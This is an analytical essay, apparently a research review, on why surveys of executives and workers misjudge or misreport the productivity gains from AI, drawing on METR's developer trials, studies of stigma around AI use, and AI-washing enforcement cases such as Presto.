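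Optimism about the future could produce the same match. The executives expected the implied gain to rise by 1.2 points between 2025 and 2026, which happens to equal the gap in 2025. But they expected the reported gain to rise by 1.2 points too, so they didn't expect the gap to narrow. The agreement across four sectors is weaker evidence than it seems, because executives in a sector with high hopes for AI are likely to give high answers to all the questions.

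The match also requires a rather strict delay in revenue. About 59% of firms had invested in AI in 2025, and 85% expected to in 2026. If revenue takes a year to arrive, firms that first invested in 2026 should have contributed nothing to that year's implied gain. Comparing them with firms that had already invested would test this without a new survey.

Large firms expected AI to reduce their employment by 0.7% in 2026, which accounts for more than a quarter of their 2.41% implied gain for that year, so late revenue can't explain all of the match with the gain they reported for 2025. Small firms expected no such cuts, and they reported a gain of 1.67% for 2025 against an implied gain of 1.62% for 2026. Their match is therefore much better evidence for delay.

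The link between spending and gains is also ambiguous. Among firms that invested in AI, those that spent more in 2025 did not have significantly larger implied gains that year, but they expected larger gains in 2026. The spending may take time to pay off, or executives who have committed more money may expect more from it.

From 2022 to 2025, the panel's average forecasts of revenue growth by sector were close to what the same firms later reported. But those forecasts were of total revenue, not of the part that AI would cause.

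Delay is plausible, but the evidence for it so far is weak. Outside data are also inconclusive. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) found that large listed companies with deeper AI adoption don't consistently have higher revenue per employee. Syverson, who helped develop the J-curve, wrote in August (Economic Innovation Group, 2026) that economists could not yet be certain whether AI was affecting productivity across the economy.

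A survey of the same firms after the end of 2026 would be a better test. If revenue arrives a year late, the implied gain should be about 1.8% for 2026 and about 3.0% for 2027. If the implied gain for 2026 is still around 0.6%, and the executives by then expect the jump in 2027, optimism would be the more likely explanation. The panel answered some AI questions again in the first quarter of 2026. The Fuqua School of Business' *CFO Outlook Holds Up Despite Continued Tariff Concerns, Uncertainty* describes the results as a continuation of the earlier trends, but the first quarter was too soon to test for a year's delay.

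Even a result of 1.8% would not be conclusive, since executives who had become more enthusiastic about AI might credit it with more of their revenue. Independent records could at least show whether the firms reporting the largest gains later had faster growth in revenue per worker. If the expected revenue growth doesn't occur, the survey won't show whether executives exaggerated or defined productivity more broadly. The researchers could test this by asking a random half of the panel about "output per worker" and the other half about "sales per employee".

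### When time savings don't become output

The Korean worker survey suggests how executives could report a productivity gain that doesn't increase revenue, even if nobody exaggerates. An executive who notices that staff finish their tasks sooner may report higher productivity without knowing that staff spend the saved time on breaks.

Suh and Oh found a near-zero correlation (0.008) between time savings and output changes, and mixing different kinds of workers does not explain it. Among workers with similar jobs and backgrounds, each additional percentage point of time saved was associated with 0.000 points of extra output (95% confidence interval about −0.3 to +0.3). If workers had put all their saved time into production, the figure would have been about one. Taken at face value, the survey results rule that out, but workers could still have turned up to about a third of their savings into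 output. The true share could be higher still if some respondents answered carelessly.

The evidence that the rest became leisure is less direct. Suh and Oh distinguish time at work from time spent working, and find that AI raised the share of users' time going to on-the-job leisure by 1.3 percentage points. Users said they saved 3.8% of their working time. The two percentages have different bases, but the gap is large enough to suggest that leisure accounts for only part of the saving. Workers who saved more time also reported a larger improvement in job satisfaction, after allowing for changes in output. This fits the leisure explanation, though people who like AI might give favourable answers to both questions.

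Some of the output may be missing because users are still learning the tools, as the J-curve would predict. Among users who said their output had fallen, 40.4% said they were not yet used to the tools.

Even a real time saving can therefore mislead a forecaster. If Korean workers turn only a third of their saved time into output, the Bank of Korea's potential gain of at most 1.0% shrinks to about 0.3%, even if every worker reported the saving correctly. That share could also change over time. When one of the insurer's clerks retires, the manager may realize that the other nine can handle all the claims, and slack built up over several years would become a productivity gain all at once. Timed experiments on individuals can measure how much faster people work with AI, but not what they or their employers do with the saved time.

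Forecasts based on executives' answers are also sensitive to overstatement. The NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI*, a summary of the four-country survey, gives an expected output gain of about 0.8% over three years. This figure reverses the implied-gain calculation by adding the expected changes in productivity (+1.4%) and employment (−0.7%). In the finance executives' forecasts for 2026, the implied gain was 60% of the reported one. If the true productivity gain in the four countries were also 60% of the forecast, the output gain would fall from about 0.8% to 0.2%. That ratio may be too pessimistic for the four-country survey, because its executives were already thinking about sales per employee.

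## Why workers misjudge the time AI saves them

People can be wrong about how much time AI saves them even when they have no reason to impress anyone. The best evidence comes from software development, where researchers have timed programmers on similar tasks with and without AI. In one trial in early 2025, experienced programmers believed AI had cut their working time by a fifth, when it had made their work take almost a fifth longer.

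### The 2025 trial

METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems, ran the trial from February to June 2025 with 16 developers who had spent an average of five years on large open-source software projects (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). The developers listed 246 real tasks, mostly bug fixes and new features, which took two hours on average. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI, and a simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI for that task. When they could, they mostly chose Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models.

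Before starting, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they thought it had cut it by 20%. The tasks actually took 19% longer when the developers could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%.

The developers logged their own hours after each task, and those logs revealed a slowdown that contradicted what they believed. If they had wanted to make AI look good, they could have shaded the logs too. They also had a fair idea of which tasks would be long, since the correlation between forecast and actual time was 0.64 with AI and 0.59 without. They misjudged the difference AI made, which nobody can observe directly because nobody does the same task both with and without AI.

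Outside experts' predictions were even less accurate, although METR offered them money for accuracy. The 34 economists expected AI to cut the time by 39%, and the 54 machine-learning specialists expected it to cut the time by 38%.

The slowdown result is out of date because the models used are nearly two years old. It also came from developers who knew their projects so well that AI had unusually little to offer them. The gap between AI's perceived and measured effects may last longer, since better tools don't necessarily make people better at judging their own time.

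### Developers who refuse to work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who completed over 800 tasks. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) estimates that AI cut task time by 18% for the returning developers and by 4% for the new ones. The confidence intervals for the change in task time (−38% to +9% and −15% to +9%) both include zero. METR thinks the true savings were probably larger.

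The main reason is that more developers than before refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, so the trial left out the people who expected the most from AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged some others.

Some developers who did take part left out some of the tasks AI would have helped with most. Between 30% and 50% of developers said they had held back tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but twenty by hand.

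Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. AI halves the time for four of them and makes no difference to the other six, so it saves her 20 of the 100 hours, or 20%. If she submits only the other six to a trial, the trial measures no saving. If she holds back just two of the four that AI speeds up, it measures a saving of 12.5%.

One participant completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. Others worked on something else while an AI agent ran and found it hard to say how long each task had taken. METR therefore considers its own estimates unreliable.

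Developers who refuse to give up AI clearly value it, but they may not know how much time it saves. Many in the first trial kept using Cursor even though AI had slowed them down.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (late November 2026) tries to work around the refusals. All participants used AI on the same task, but each was randomly assigned a model. Those with Anthropic's Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what those with the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. This shows how fast the tools are improving, but not how much time either model saves compared with using no AI. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study* argues that AI is now so widely used in software that nobody is likely to repeat the 2025 measurements.

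Other evidence also suggests that AI now speeds up some technical work considerably. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's research and concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR tentatively credited AI with around 80% of the acceleration. But the evidence included staff surveys, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

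### The error can go either way

In an earlier experiment, programmers seem to have underestimated their gain. Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, hired 95 freelancers in 2022 to write a simple web server as fast as they could. A random 45 got GitHub Copilot, an AI tool that suggests code as the programmer types. Among those who finished, Copilot users took an average of 71 minutes, 55.8% less than the others' 161. Yet the users estimated that it made them only 35% more productive, which corresponds to about 26% less time.

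This evidence of underestimation is weaker than the METR trial's evidence of overestimation. The confidence interval for the time saved runs from 21% to 89%, so the true saving could have been as small as the users thought. The result is also specific to an easy, self-contained task. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of the research, reports that every later study of a broader group of developers found a smaller effect.

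The freelancers without Copilot saw only a one-minute demonstration, and they also guessed 35%. Using the tool for an hour had apparently taught the others nothing about how much time it saved. METR's developers barely changed their estimate either, going from 24% to 20% over many hours of work. In both studies, people seem to have reported roughly what they had expected, so they underestimated the tool when it did better than that and overestimated it when it did worse.

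Few studies compare workers' beliefs about AI's effects with measurements of the same workers. METR (2026) wrote in May that it knew of only one study, its own 2025 trial, with survey and field-experiment results for the same population and measure. A few others come close. Stray and colleagues tracked 703 code repositories for two years and also asked developers how productive they felt, according to *Equal Access, Unequal Gains?* (2026). The developers felt more productive, but measures such as weekly code changes didn't rise significantly. Such counts are a crude measure of output. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports that studies that identify AI users from software records have found increases in completed code changes ranging from a few percent to over 60%.

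*The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compared expected and actual time savings on 24 short tasks outside software, such as arithmetic and naming Olympic medalists. One group predicted how long the tasks would take with and without an AI chatbot, and another group did them. The first group expected AI to save 55.7 seconds per task. It saved 7.5 seconds, a saving small enough to be due to chance. Because different people made the predictions and did the tasks, the study measures the average error in expectations, not whether individuals misremember their own work.

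| Who and when | Estimated effect of AI on time | Measured effect | Same people? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freelance programmers, 2022 | −26% | −56% | Yes, against a control group |
| Experienced developers, early 2025 | −20% | +19% | Yes |
| Online participants on short tasks, 2026 | −56% | −8% | No |

Overestimates seem more common in software research. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund, 2026) reviewed studies of AI coding assistants and found that results based on opinions were mostly positive, while objective measurements were more often neutral or negative. But the studies used different tasks and definitions of productivity, so the review can't show how large the overestimate is. The ratios in the table also can't be used to correct a national figure such as Bick, Blandin and Deming's, because their respondents do all kinds of jobs.

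### Where the error comes from

Workers may overestimate the time AI saves because work feels shorter when it takes less effort. In a separate study of 1,237 people, *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) found that using AI lowered reported effort by 0.61 points on a seven-point scale, although people took about as long with it as without it. Yu and her co-authors suggest that the lower effort may contribute to the overestimate. The evidence is indirect, because the people who predicted the times hadn't done the tasks. A better test would ask people who had just finished a task with AI how long it took. Some of METR's developers also said that AI made work easier, but METR couldn't tell whether they were trading speed for ease.

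People may also forget the time they spend waiting for AI and checking its work. METR's screen recordings suggest that developers who could use AI spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output and another 4% waiting for it. If they had forgotten all of that time, a task that took 119 minutes would have seemed to take about 104. They thought it took 80, so waiting and checking could explain at most 15 minutes of the 39-minute error.

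On short tasks, people overlook the time it takes to write a prompt. Participants in Yu and colleagues' experiment expected a task to take 43.3 seconds in total with AI, but writing the prompt alone took 48.7 seconds, and dealing with the answer took another 37.6. On the easiest tasks, using AI was ten seconds slower than working without it.

Sometimes a colleague checks the work. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied records from 718 firms and found that AI agents made programmers more productive at writing code, but that colleagues then took longer to review it and sent more of it back for changes. A programmer can report her own saving correctly without knowing about the reviewer's extra time. If a survey asks only about time saved, the reviewer has nowhere to report that extra time.

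Workers may overestimate the time AI saves them because they remember its successes better than its failures. This explanation is plausible but untested. One developer in METR's study, who was new to a tool he needed, thought that AI had saved him three hours. Another wasted at least an hour trying to get AI to solve a problem before throwing the code away. The developers rejected more than half of what Cursor generated, so they had many failures they could have forgotten. Researchers could test the explanation by asking workers for an estimate after every task and comparing the average with their overall estimate at the end.

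The hardest thing for workers to estimate is how long their work would have taken without AI, which is what Bick, Blandin and Deming ask their respondents. People can judge this quite well for short, familiar tasks. Yu and colleagues' participants predicted 99 seconds without AI, and the actual average was 93.7, so nearly all the error in their estimated savings came from misjudging the time with AI. A month of varied work is much harder to judge. Between February and April 2026, METR asked 349 technical workers how long last month's work would have taken without AI, and what fraction of its value they would have produced without it. Someone who answers "two months" to the first question should answer "half" to the second, but the two sets of answers were noticeably inconsistent.

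AI also changes which tasks people do. Suppose one of the insurer's clerks starts sending every claimant a personal letter, which takes her five minutes with AI and would take 30 without it. AI makes her six times as fast at writing these letters, but without it she would have sent a standard form, so it doesn't save her 25 minutes per letter. This may be why METR's respondents reported a median threefold increase in speed but only a 1.4 to 2 times increase in the value of their work. A similar problem affects estimates that don't rely on memory. METR (2026) examined records of seven staff members' work with an AI coding agent and estimated that they finished those tasks 1.5 to 13 times as fast, but the author believes their true productivity gain was substantially lower.

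Experience doesn't reliably correct the error. Yu and colleagues randomly assigned some participants to do two tasks with AI while others worked alone. Those who had used AI then chose it for 44.5% of the easy tasks that followed, compared with 27.7% for the others, and were more inclined to think it was faster. The experiment lasted only one session, so it can't show what happens over months of use.

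### Why anonymity doesn't help

An anonymous survey gives people less reason to shade their answers, but it can't correct their mistaken beliefs. If METR's developers had answered anonymously, they would presumably still have said that AI saved them 20% of their time. Survey methods that hide what each person answered, such as list experiments and randomized response, can recover only the respondents' honest opinion, even if they work perfectly. Self-image could have influenced that opinion too, but a developer who has convinced himself that he is good with AI will give the same answer in private.

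Workers might estimate the time AI saves them more accurately if they knew about earlier misjudgments. METR's own staff, who know about the 2025 trial, reported smaller gains than any other group in its 2026 survey. METR leans towards thinking that this knowledge made their estimates more accurate, but they may have overcorrected, or AI may help less with their kind of work.

An executive who asks staff how much time AI saves them can pass on their error in good faith. For example, a software company might have 200 developers in the same position as those in the 2025 trial. Some tell the chief executive that AI saves them 10% of their time, others say 30%, and the average is 20%. She therefore reports 25% more output per hour to a central-bank survey. But if the work actually takes 19% longer, output per hour has fallen by 16%. Averaging 200 answers doesn't remove an error they all share,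 and having so many may make her more confident in the figure.

A few extreme answers can also strongly affect the average. If nine people report no gain and one reports a 10x gain, the mean is 1.9x. In a LessWrong post, wunan quotes figures that Anthropic published for its Opus 4.5 model, in which heavy users among its staff reported a median gain of 2x and a mean of over 3x. According to METR, that survey had fewer than 20 respondents. METR looked closely at seven people in its own survey who had repeatedly claimed gains of 10x or more. It could see the work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated the increase in value.

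Most executives in the four-country survey reported no effect on productivity, so they can't simply have been passing on optimistic staff estimates. The finance executives who reported larger gains than their revenue and employment figures implied may have passed on such estimates in some cases. METR recommends that AI companies ask managers or productivity researchers about gains, since they may have a better view than individual staff. But a manager's answer is independent of staff estimates only if it is based on other evidence. The insurer's manager, for instance, could compare claims settled per paid hour before and after the AI tool arrived, provided the mix of claims hadn't changed.

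## Social desirability: hiding AI use and overstating its benefits

A worker may know exactly how much time AI saves her and still give a false answer because the true one would embarrass or harm her. *The Social Desirability Atlas* (Bursztyn, Haaland and colleagues, 2025) defines social desirability bias as a systematic gap between a respondent's true answer and the one she gives when she expects someone to judge it against a social norm. The norm is the answer she believes people in her group think she should give. She weighs the consequences of departing from it against the discomfort of lying.

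For answers in numbers, such as weekly hours of AI use, a simple version of this trade-off is

answer = truth + b × (norm − truth)

where b is zero for someone who always tells the truth and one for someone who always gives the approved answer. Suppose staff at one insurer use AI for six hours a week and think they ought to use it for ten. Staff at a rival use it for four hours and think they shouldn't use it at all. If b is 0.25, the first group reports seven hours and the second reports three. The average of five hours is right, but the difference between the firms has doubled from two hours to four. A study that compares firms that encourage AI with firms that don't could therefore greatly exaggerate what encouragement achieves.

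Bursztyn and colleagues distinguish three motives. The first is material cost. A paralegal whose firm bans ChatGPT may deny using it because she could lose her job. (This is also strategic misreporting.) The second is social image. A programmer may say he wrote his code unaided because he doesn't want his colleagues to think he is incompetent. The third is self-image. A copywriter who is proud of her craft might tell an anonymous web survey that AI only checks her spelling, when it writes her first drafts.

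Anonymity can weaken the first two motives but not the third. In a Norwegian experiment that Bursztyn and colleagues describe, 4.2% of people interviewed by telephone falsely claimed to have voted in a local election, compared with 2.8% of those who answered online. Removing the interviewer reduced the rate of false claims by only a third.

### Denials and false claims when the truth is known

Bursztyn and colleagues also collected studies that compared people's answers to direct questions with evidence of what the same people had done.

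| Act | Did it but denied it | Did not do it but claimed it |
|---|---|---|
| *Disapproved* | | |
| Cheating in an online prediction game | 90% | 0% |
| Tax evasion by Ugandan firms | 85% | 5% |
| Smoking, female soldiers | 33% | 2% |
| Cheating in an online dice game | 29% | 1% |
| Smoking during pregnancy | 18% | 1% |
| *Approved* | | |
| Returning money received by mistake | 30% | 63% |
| Voting, New Zealand 2017 | 0% | 29% |
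| Voting, UK 2017 | 2% | 27% |
| Completing higher education | 4% | 12% |
| Covid vaccination | 2% | 8% |

People who had done something socially disapproved of were far more likely to deny it than others were to falsely admit to it. For approved acts, false claims were more common than false denials. Forgetting could explain the denials in the top half of the table, since people forget things they did more easily than they remember things they didn't do. But it can't explain why non-voters claim to have voted.

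The size of the bias varies widely. At an insurer where half the staff used AI, the share measured by a survey would be 41.5% if they answered like the pregnant smokers, but only 10% if they answered like the Ugandan firms. Using AI at work is rarely a crime, so the lower rates of underreporting are probably a better guide, though none of these studies was about AI.

The table covers only yes-or-no questions, while surveys about AI's benefits usually ask for an amount. In another of the studies, Canadian adults reported an average of 49 minutes of physical activity, but motion sensors recorded 23. A worker might similarly overstate the hours AI saves her if her company admires AI users. But some of the Canadians may have misjudged how active they were, so we can't attribute the whole gap to social desirability bias.

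### How colleagues judge people who use AI

Workers have some reason to fear disapproval. *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025) found in four experiments with 4,439 people that those who use AI at work expect others to think less of them, and that others do. *Impressions of employees who use AI at work* (2024), an earlier poster on the research, reports that participants rated employees who got help from AI as lazier, less diligent and less competent than employees who got other help or none. It also reports that in a hiring task that rewarded good choices, evaluators who didn't use AI themselves hired AI users less often.

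The penalty also appears when the work is identical. Engineers who reviewed the same code rated its author's competence 9% lower if they believed the author had used AI, according to Acar, Gai and colleagues (2025) in *Research: The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work*. The penalty was larger for women and older workers. The software company Atlassian ran a similar experiment on written work with 961 American office workers. Participants rated writers who disclosed AI use as lazier and less principled, according to *New research shows honesty about AI use at work is backfiring*.

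These experiments show that workers have a motive to hide AI use, but not that they lie about it in surveys. *Secret Use of Large Language Model (LLM)* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes people who don't volunteer that they used AI but would admit it if asked from people who would deny it even then. Only the second group gives false answers to surveys. In an experiment with 300 users, the intention to hide AI use even from someone who asked was 54% for tasks such as work assignments and academic writing, and 16% for looking up general information.

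Many polls about hidden AI use don't make this distinction. *Workers say AI makes them look more skilled than they are* (Euronews, 2026) reports a poll by the company Use.AI in which 39% of workers said they had submitted AI-assisted work without mentioning it. Most workplaces don't require workers to mention it, and these workers were evidently willing to tell a pollster.

Fear of disapproval can also make people use AI less. Almog (2026), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, hired 450 American freelancers to sort blurred images into 16 categories. After choosing a category, each worker saw an AI's suggestion, which was right 85% of the time, and could switch to it. A human resources specialist then scored the workers, and higher scores improved their chances of a repeat job at double the pay. The specialist saw every worker's accuracy and, for some workers, also saw how often they had switched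 to the AI's answer.

Workers switched 30.5% of the time when the specialist couldn't see it, and 26.2% when she could. Their accuracy fell from 79.1% to 76.4%, which means between one and two more wrong answers in 50 images. They switched less when she could see it even though they knew she had instructions to judge them only on how accurate they would be in the same job with the same AI.

Almog explains the result with a simple model. Let p be a worker's confidence in her own answer and κ the AI's chance of being right. If the evaluator sees only accuracy, the worker should switch whenever p is below κ. If the evaluator can also see how often she switches, she switches only when

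p < κ − λ

where λ is the penalty she expects for relying on AI, measured in accuracy. With κ at 0.85 and λ at 0.10, a worker who is 80% sure of her answer keeps it, although the AI would be right more often. If the evaluator instead rewards reliance on AI, λ is negative. At −0.10, a worker who is 90% sure gives up her answer for one that is more likely to be wrong. Accuracy therefore falls whether the norm is for AI or against it.

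The fear of a penalty was realistic. Almog later asked some of the workers to rate one another, and their pay depended on picking accurate partners. They lowered a worker's rating slightly more for three extra uses of the AI's answer than for one wrong answer. In a companion experiment, people followed the AI less when others could see whether they did, even though nobody's judgment affected their pay, so fear of losing money can't be the only motive.

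Even if Almog's workers answered a survey truthfully, it could show less AI use where evaluators were watching. In that case, the stigma would have reduced the real gain, and the survey would have measured that smaller gain correctly.

The penalty may fade as AI becomes ordinary. *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases* (2026) found no penalty for disclosing AI help in code review among people who used AI routinely. Its confidence interval excluded a penalty as large as the one Gai and colleagues had measured, and in Gai's data, too, reviewers who had adopted AI imposed almost no penalty. But the newer study presented AI only as a human author's assistant, which may also have lowered the penalty. Familiarity also doesn't always reduce it. In *Influence of physician and consumer demographics on AI-use penalties in primary care*, 1,030 people assessed advertisements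 for fictitious family doctors and rated the doctors who used AI as less warm and competent. The effect was stronger among younger participants.

### Students' answers about themselves and their peers

The best-known attempt to measure how many people hide their AI use is *Underreporting of AI use* (2026), for which Yier Ling, Alex Kale and Alex Imas surveyed 338 undergraduates at the University of Chicago. About 60% said they used AI, but the students estimated that about 90% of their peers did. When asked how often they used it, their most common answer was zero to one day a week, while their median answer about others was four to five days.

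Ling and her co-authors used peer questions, an old method for sensitive subjects. A student who is ashamed of using AI may lie about herself, but she loses nothing by saying that her friends use it. Since the respondents and their peers belong to the same population, the share of respondents who say they use AI should match their average estimate for their peers if everyone is honest and well informed. If 90% of students used AI and only 60% admitted it, a third of the users denied it.

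Imas thinks the true figure is close to 90%, partly because he sees ChatGPT open on laptops when he walks around his lectures, but he acknowledges that he has no record of actual use (Chicago Booth Review, *Why Students Lie About Using AI*, 2025). The researchers also asked 98 undergraduates to explain the gap, and the students mostly pointed to shame and a fear of seeming incompetent, according to the University of Chicago. These answers are evidence of a stigma, but the students were guessing why other people had answered as they did.

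The Hechinger Report describes the 90% figure as the share of students who believed that the average student on campus used AI. If that was the question, the 90% and 60% figures aren't comparable. Suppose exactly 60% of students use AI. The average student is then a user, so all 338 students could truthfully say that the average student uses AI while only 60% say that they do. The frequency answers are better evidence of a gap, because they measure students' own use and others' use both in days.

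Even a real gap could arise because students overestimate how much their peers use AI. They hear constant talk about ChatGPT and see it on screens, but they don't notice the students who aren't using it. The Hechinger Report notes that students make the same mistake about how much their peers drink. In *Are they just delegating?*, Albers, Strauß and colleagues (2026) also found that teachers and students at German universities each overestimated how much the other group said it used AI. Participants could earn bonuses for matching the other group's own answers, so anyone who suspected widespread lying should have lowered their guess. The overestimates therefore suggest misperception. But teachers know less about students than students know about each other, so the evidence applies only loosely to Chicago.

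Students might also unintentionally underestimate their own use. Yu and colleagues asked people how they would like to do short tasks, and compared the answers with what people did when AI was available. Almost nobody said they would use AI to find another word for "enjoy", but 54% did. Someone who uses AI so casually could easily forget doing so.

Chat logs can show whether people misreport their AI use, though not always why. *LLMs as Oracles* (2026) compared users' descriptions of how they used chatbots with logs they donated. Having the AI make decisions was the most common use in the logs but ranked third in users' accounts. Using it to help them deliberate ranked second to last in the logs but second in their accounts. People described a more respectable kind of use than the logs showed. They presumably knew the researchers would see the logs, so a flattering self-image is a more likely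 explanation than deliberate lying.

Some students seem to hide AI use when it is clearly against the rules. Nguyen and Goto report in *Unmasking academic cheating behavior in the artificial intelligence era* that the rate of AI cheating among Vietnamese students was almost three times as high in a list experiment, which conceals individual answers, as when students were asked directly. This doesn't show how many students, let alone workers, would deny using AI when nobody has forbidden it.

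The Chicago survey also dates from early 2025. In spring 2026, 84% of students surveyed at another university said they used generative AI at least weekly, according to levon003's *Undergraduate usage of generative AI in spring 2026*. The higher figure could reflect more use, less shame about admitting it, or differences between the universities.

### When the approved answer is to use AI

At many companies, it is now embarrassing to say you don't use AI. In a Howdy.com poll of more than 1,000 American professionals, 75% said their employer expected them to use AI, and one in six said they sometimes pretended to use it, according to HR Dive. Imas expects people in such workplaces to overstate their own use, reversing the gap between what they report about themselves and about their peers. Looking for that reversal would be a useful test, but it might not appear even if people do overstate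 their own use. Staff at a company where everyone talks about AI may overestimate their colleagues' use as well.

The two norms can coexist. In a poll of 2,037 American workers for the software company WalkMe, 28.3% admitted pretending to know about AI in a meeting, and 32.5% admitted passing off AI-generated work as their own (Fortune's *Workers are lying less about AI* (2026)). A year earlier, the figures were 45.2% and 48.7%. Some workers may not admit to these behaviours when asked directly, so both may be more common than the poll suggests. The decline may mean that workers are lying less, or that they have become less willing to admit it.

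Colleagues' enthusiasm for AI can also discourage people from reporting its failures. A lecturer who contributed to *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks* (2026) would not tell colleagues about a failed AI experiment because they "are in love with AI". If many people keep quiet, their colleagues hear mostly about successes and form too high an opinion of AI. They may then overstate its benefits while believing what they say.

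The direction of the bias depends on the respondent's position and audience as well as on the employer. *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission* (2026) reviews research suggesting that people judge novices more harshly than established professionals for apparent AI use, while experienced workers can sometimes present it as a sign of sophistication. Suppose a trainee at the insurer writes half her letters with ChatGPT but, fearing this judgment, tells a pollster that she doesn't use AI. Bick and his co-authors count the time savings of non-users as zero, so her denial would lower their estimates of both AI use and hours saved.

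If a third of Americans who use AI denied it, as the highest estimate based on the Chicago survey implies, and they saved as much time as other users, the true share of work hours saved in August 2026 would be about 3.2% rather than 2.1%. This correction is probably much too large for an anonymous survey of adults, most of whom aren't breaking any rule by using AI.

Suppose a chief executive has declared the company "AI-first". An employee tried the new tool and found that it slowed him down, but in the staff survey he says it saves him two hours a week. He may not trust a promise of anonymity if the survey asks for his team and job title. The interviewer may even be a colleague, as in *Uneven Self-Reported AI Use* (2026), a study of eleven teams at a software organization. The study acknowledges that this may have influenced answers but can't measure by how much. One of its questions let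 staff say they knew the AI policy and followed it, but not that they knew it and ignored it. If the employee's company also sets usage targets, he has a material reason to exaggerate.

A middle manager may overstate AI's benefits to her boss while hiding her own use from her staff. The insurer's claims manager persuaded her director to buy the AI tool, so she tells him that it saves her team more time than it does. But she doesn't want her staff to know that ChatGPT writes their performance reviews, so she understates her own use. Suppose she uses AI for four hours a week and it saves her two, but she reports two hours of use and four hours saved. Her answers imply that AI saves her two hours for every hour of use, when it really saves half an hour. This combination can especially distort estimates of how much AI helps people while they are using it. She may distort both answers further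 if she hopes to be promoted.

The furniture maker's finance chief has the least reason to distort her answer when she fills in a central bank's confidential survey, because neither her chief executive nor the firm's investors will see it. Her answer could still be biased. She approved the spending on AI and would like to think it was worthwhile, so she would probably overstate the gains rather than understate them.

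There is very little direct evidence about people like her. The peer-question study surveyed undergraduates, and the experiments on stigma mostly involved online participants, freelancers, office workers and engineers. The closest evidence that can be checked against the truth comes from the Ugandan firms, but they had a crime to hide. The many "no impact" answers in the four-country survey are evidence against a strong bias among executives, but a milder one is possible, given the finance executives whose reported gains exceeded their implied ones.

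A central bank could look for this bias by asking a random half of the executives on its panel about AI's effect at a typical competitor instead of at their own firm. If that half reported much smaller gains than the other half, executives might be overstating the gains at their own firms. But executives who hear competitors boast about AI could overestimate those competitors' gains, which would hide the bias.

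## What executives and managers gain from the claims they make

When money or jobs depend on what people say about AI, people in the same firm can have different incentives. The insurer's chief executive wants investors to believe that AI is cutting costs, because part of her pay is in shares and the share price depends on the profits investors expect. The claims manager who persuaded her director to buy the AI tool has to defend it when the licence comes up for renewal, and she has more reason to do so if her appraisal includes a target for AI use. A supervisor under her wants to keep all ten of his clerks, so he has a reason not to mention that nine could now do the work. The company that sold the tool wants a success story to show other insurers.

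Executives have to rely on what these people tell them. Rogelberg (2026), in *Thousands of CEOs admit AI had no impact on employment or productivity*, notes that the executives in the four-country survey who used AI used it for only about 1.5 hours a week. A chief executive with so little experience of the tools could unknowingly repeat the claims manager's exaggeration to investors, or miss a gain that the supervisor did not report.

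Sellers can make AI look good by testing it on work that suits it, without stating anything false. Microsoft and its subsidiary GitHub, which sell Copilot, employed three of the four researchers who ran the 2022 experiment in which the tool cut programming time by 56%. The measurement may well be right, but the task was easy and suited the tool.

### What a false statement costs

For someone willing to lie, exaggeration pays when

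G > p × C

where G is what the speaker gains if people believe the claim, p the chance of getting caught and C the penalty. The table ranks four settings from the lowest cost to the highest.

| Setting | What an exaggeration can gain | What it can cost |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential survey | Almost nothing, because no investor or customer sees the answer | Almost nothing |
| Press interview | Publicity, customers, perhaps a higher share price | Usually embarrassment; a fraud case if it misleads investors |
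| Earnings call | A higher share price | Shareholder lawsuits or a regulator's case |
| Securities filing | Money from new investors | The same, plus greater personal liability for those who sign |

Low risk doesn't make a setting unreliable if executives also have nothing to gain, as in a central bank's confidential survey. An interview is probably the least trustworthy of the four settings, since it reaches a large audience at little risk. There is still some risk, however. According to Quinn Emanuel's *The First Real Test* (2026), a law firm's review of technology fraud cases, the truck maker Nikola paid $125 million to settle a case in which regulators objected to its founder's tweets and media appearances as well as a promotional video.

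The penalty also matters only if someone can prove the statement false. A company's claim that its software takes orders without human help is easier to disprove than a chief executive's claim that AI has made her staff more productive. The chief executive can point to an internal survey in which her staff said so, and she may believe it.

### AI washing

AI washing means making false or exaggerated claims about a company's use of AI. The term comes from "greenwashing", which refers to similar claims about the environment. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, settled its first such cases in March 2024. The investment advisers Delphia and Global Predictions paid $225,000 and $175,000 over claims that they used AI to choose investments or make forecasts.

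The SEC's *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025) shows how a productivity figure can mislead investors. Presto told investors that its voice system for drive-through restaurants completed over 95% of orders without intervention, but the figure counted only intervention by restaurant staff. In the first version of Presto's own technology, workers in places such as the Philippines and India entered every order, and in a later version they still entered about 70%. In January 2023 one executive warned colleagues that investors didn't know the "AI is doing NONE of the work". Presto settled without admitting or denying the SEC's findings.

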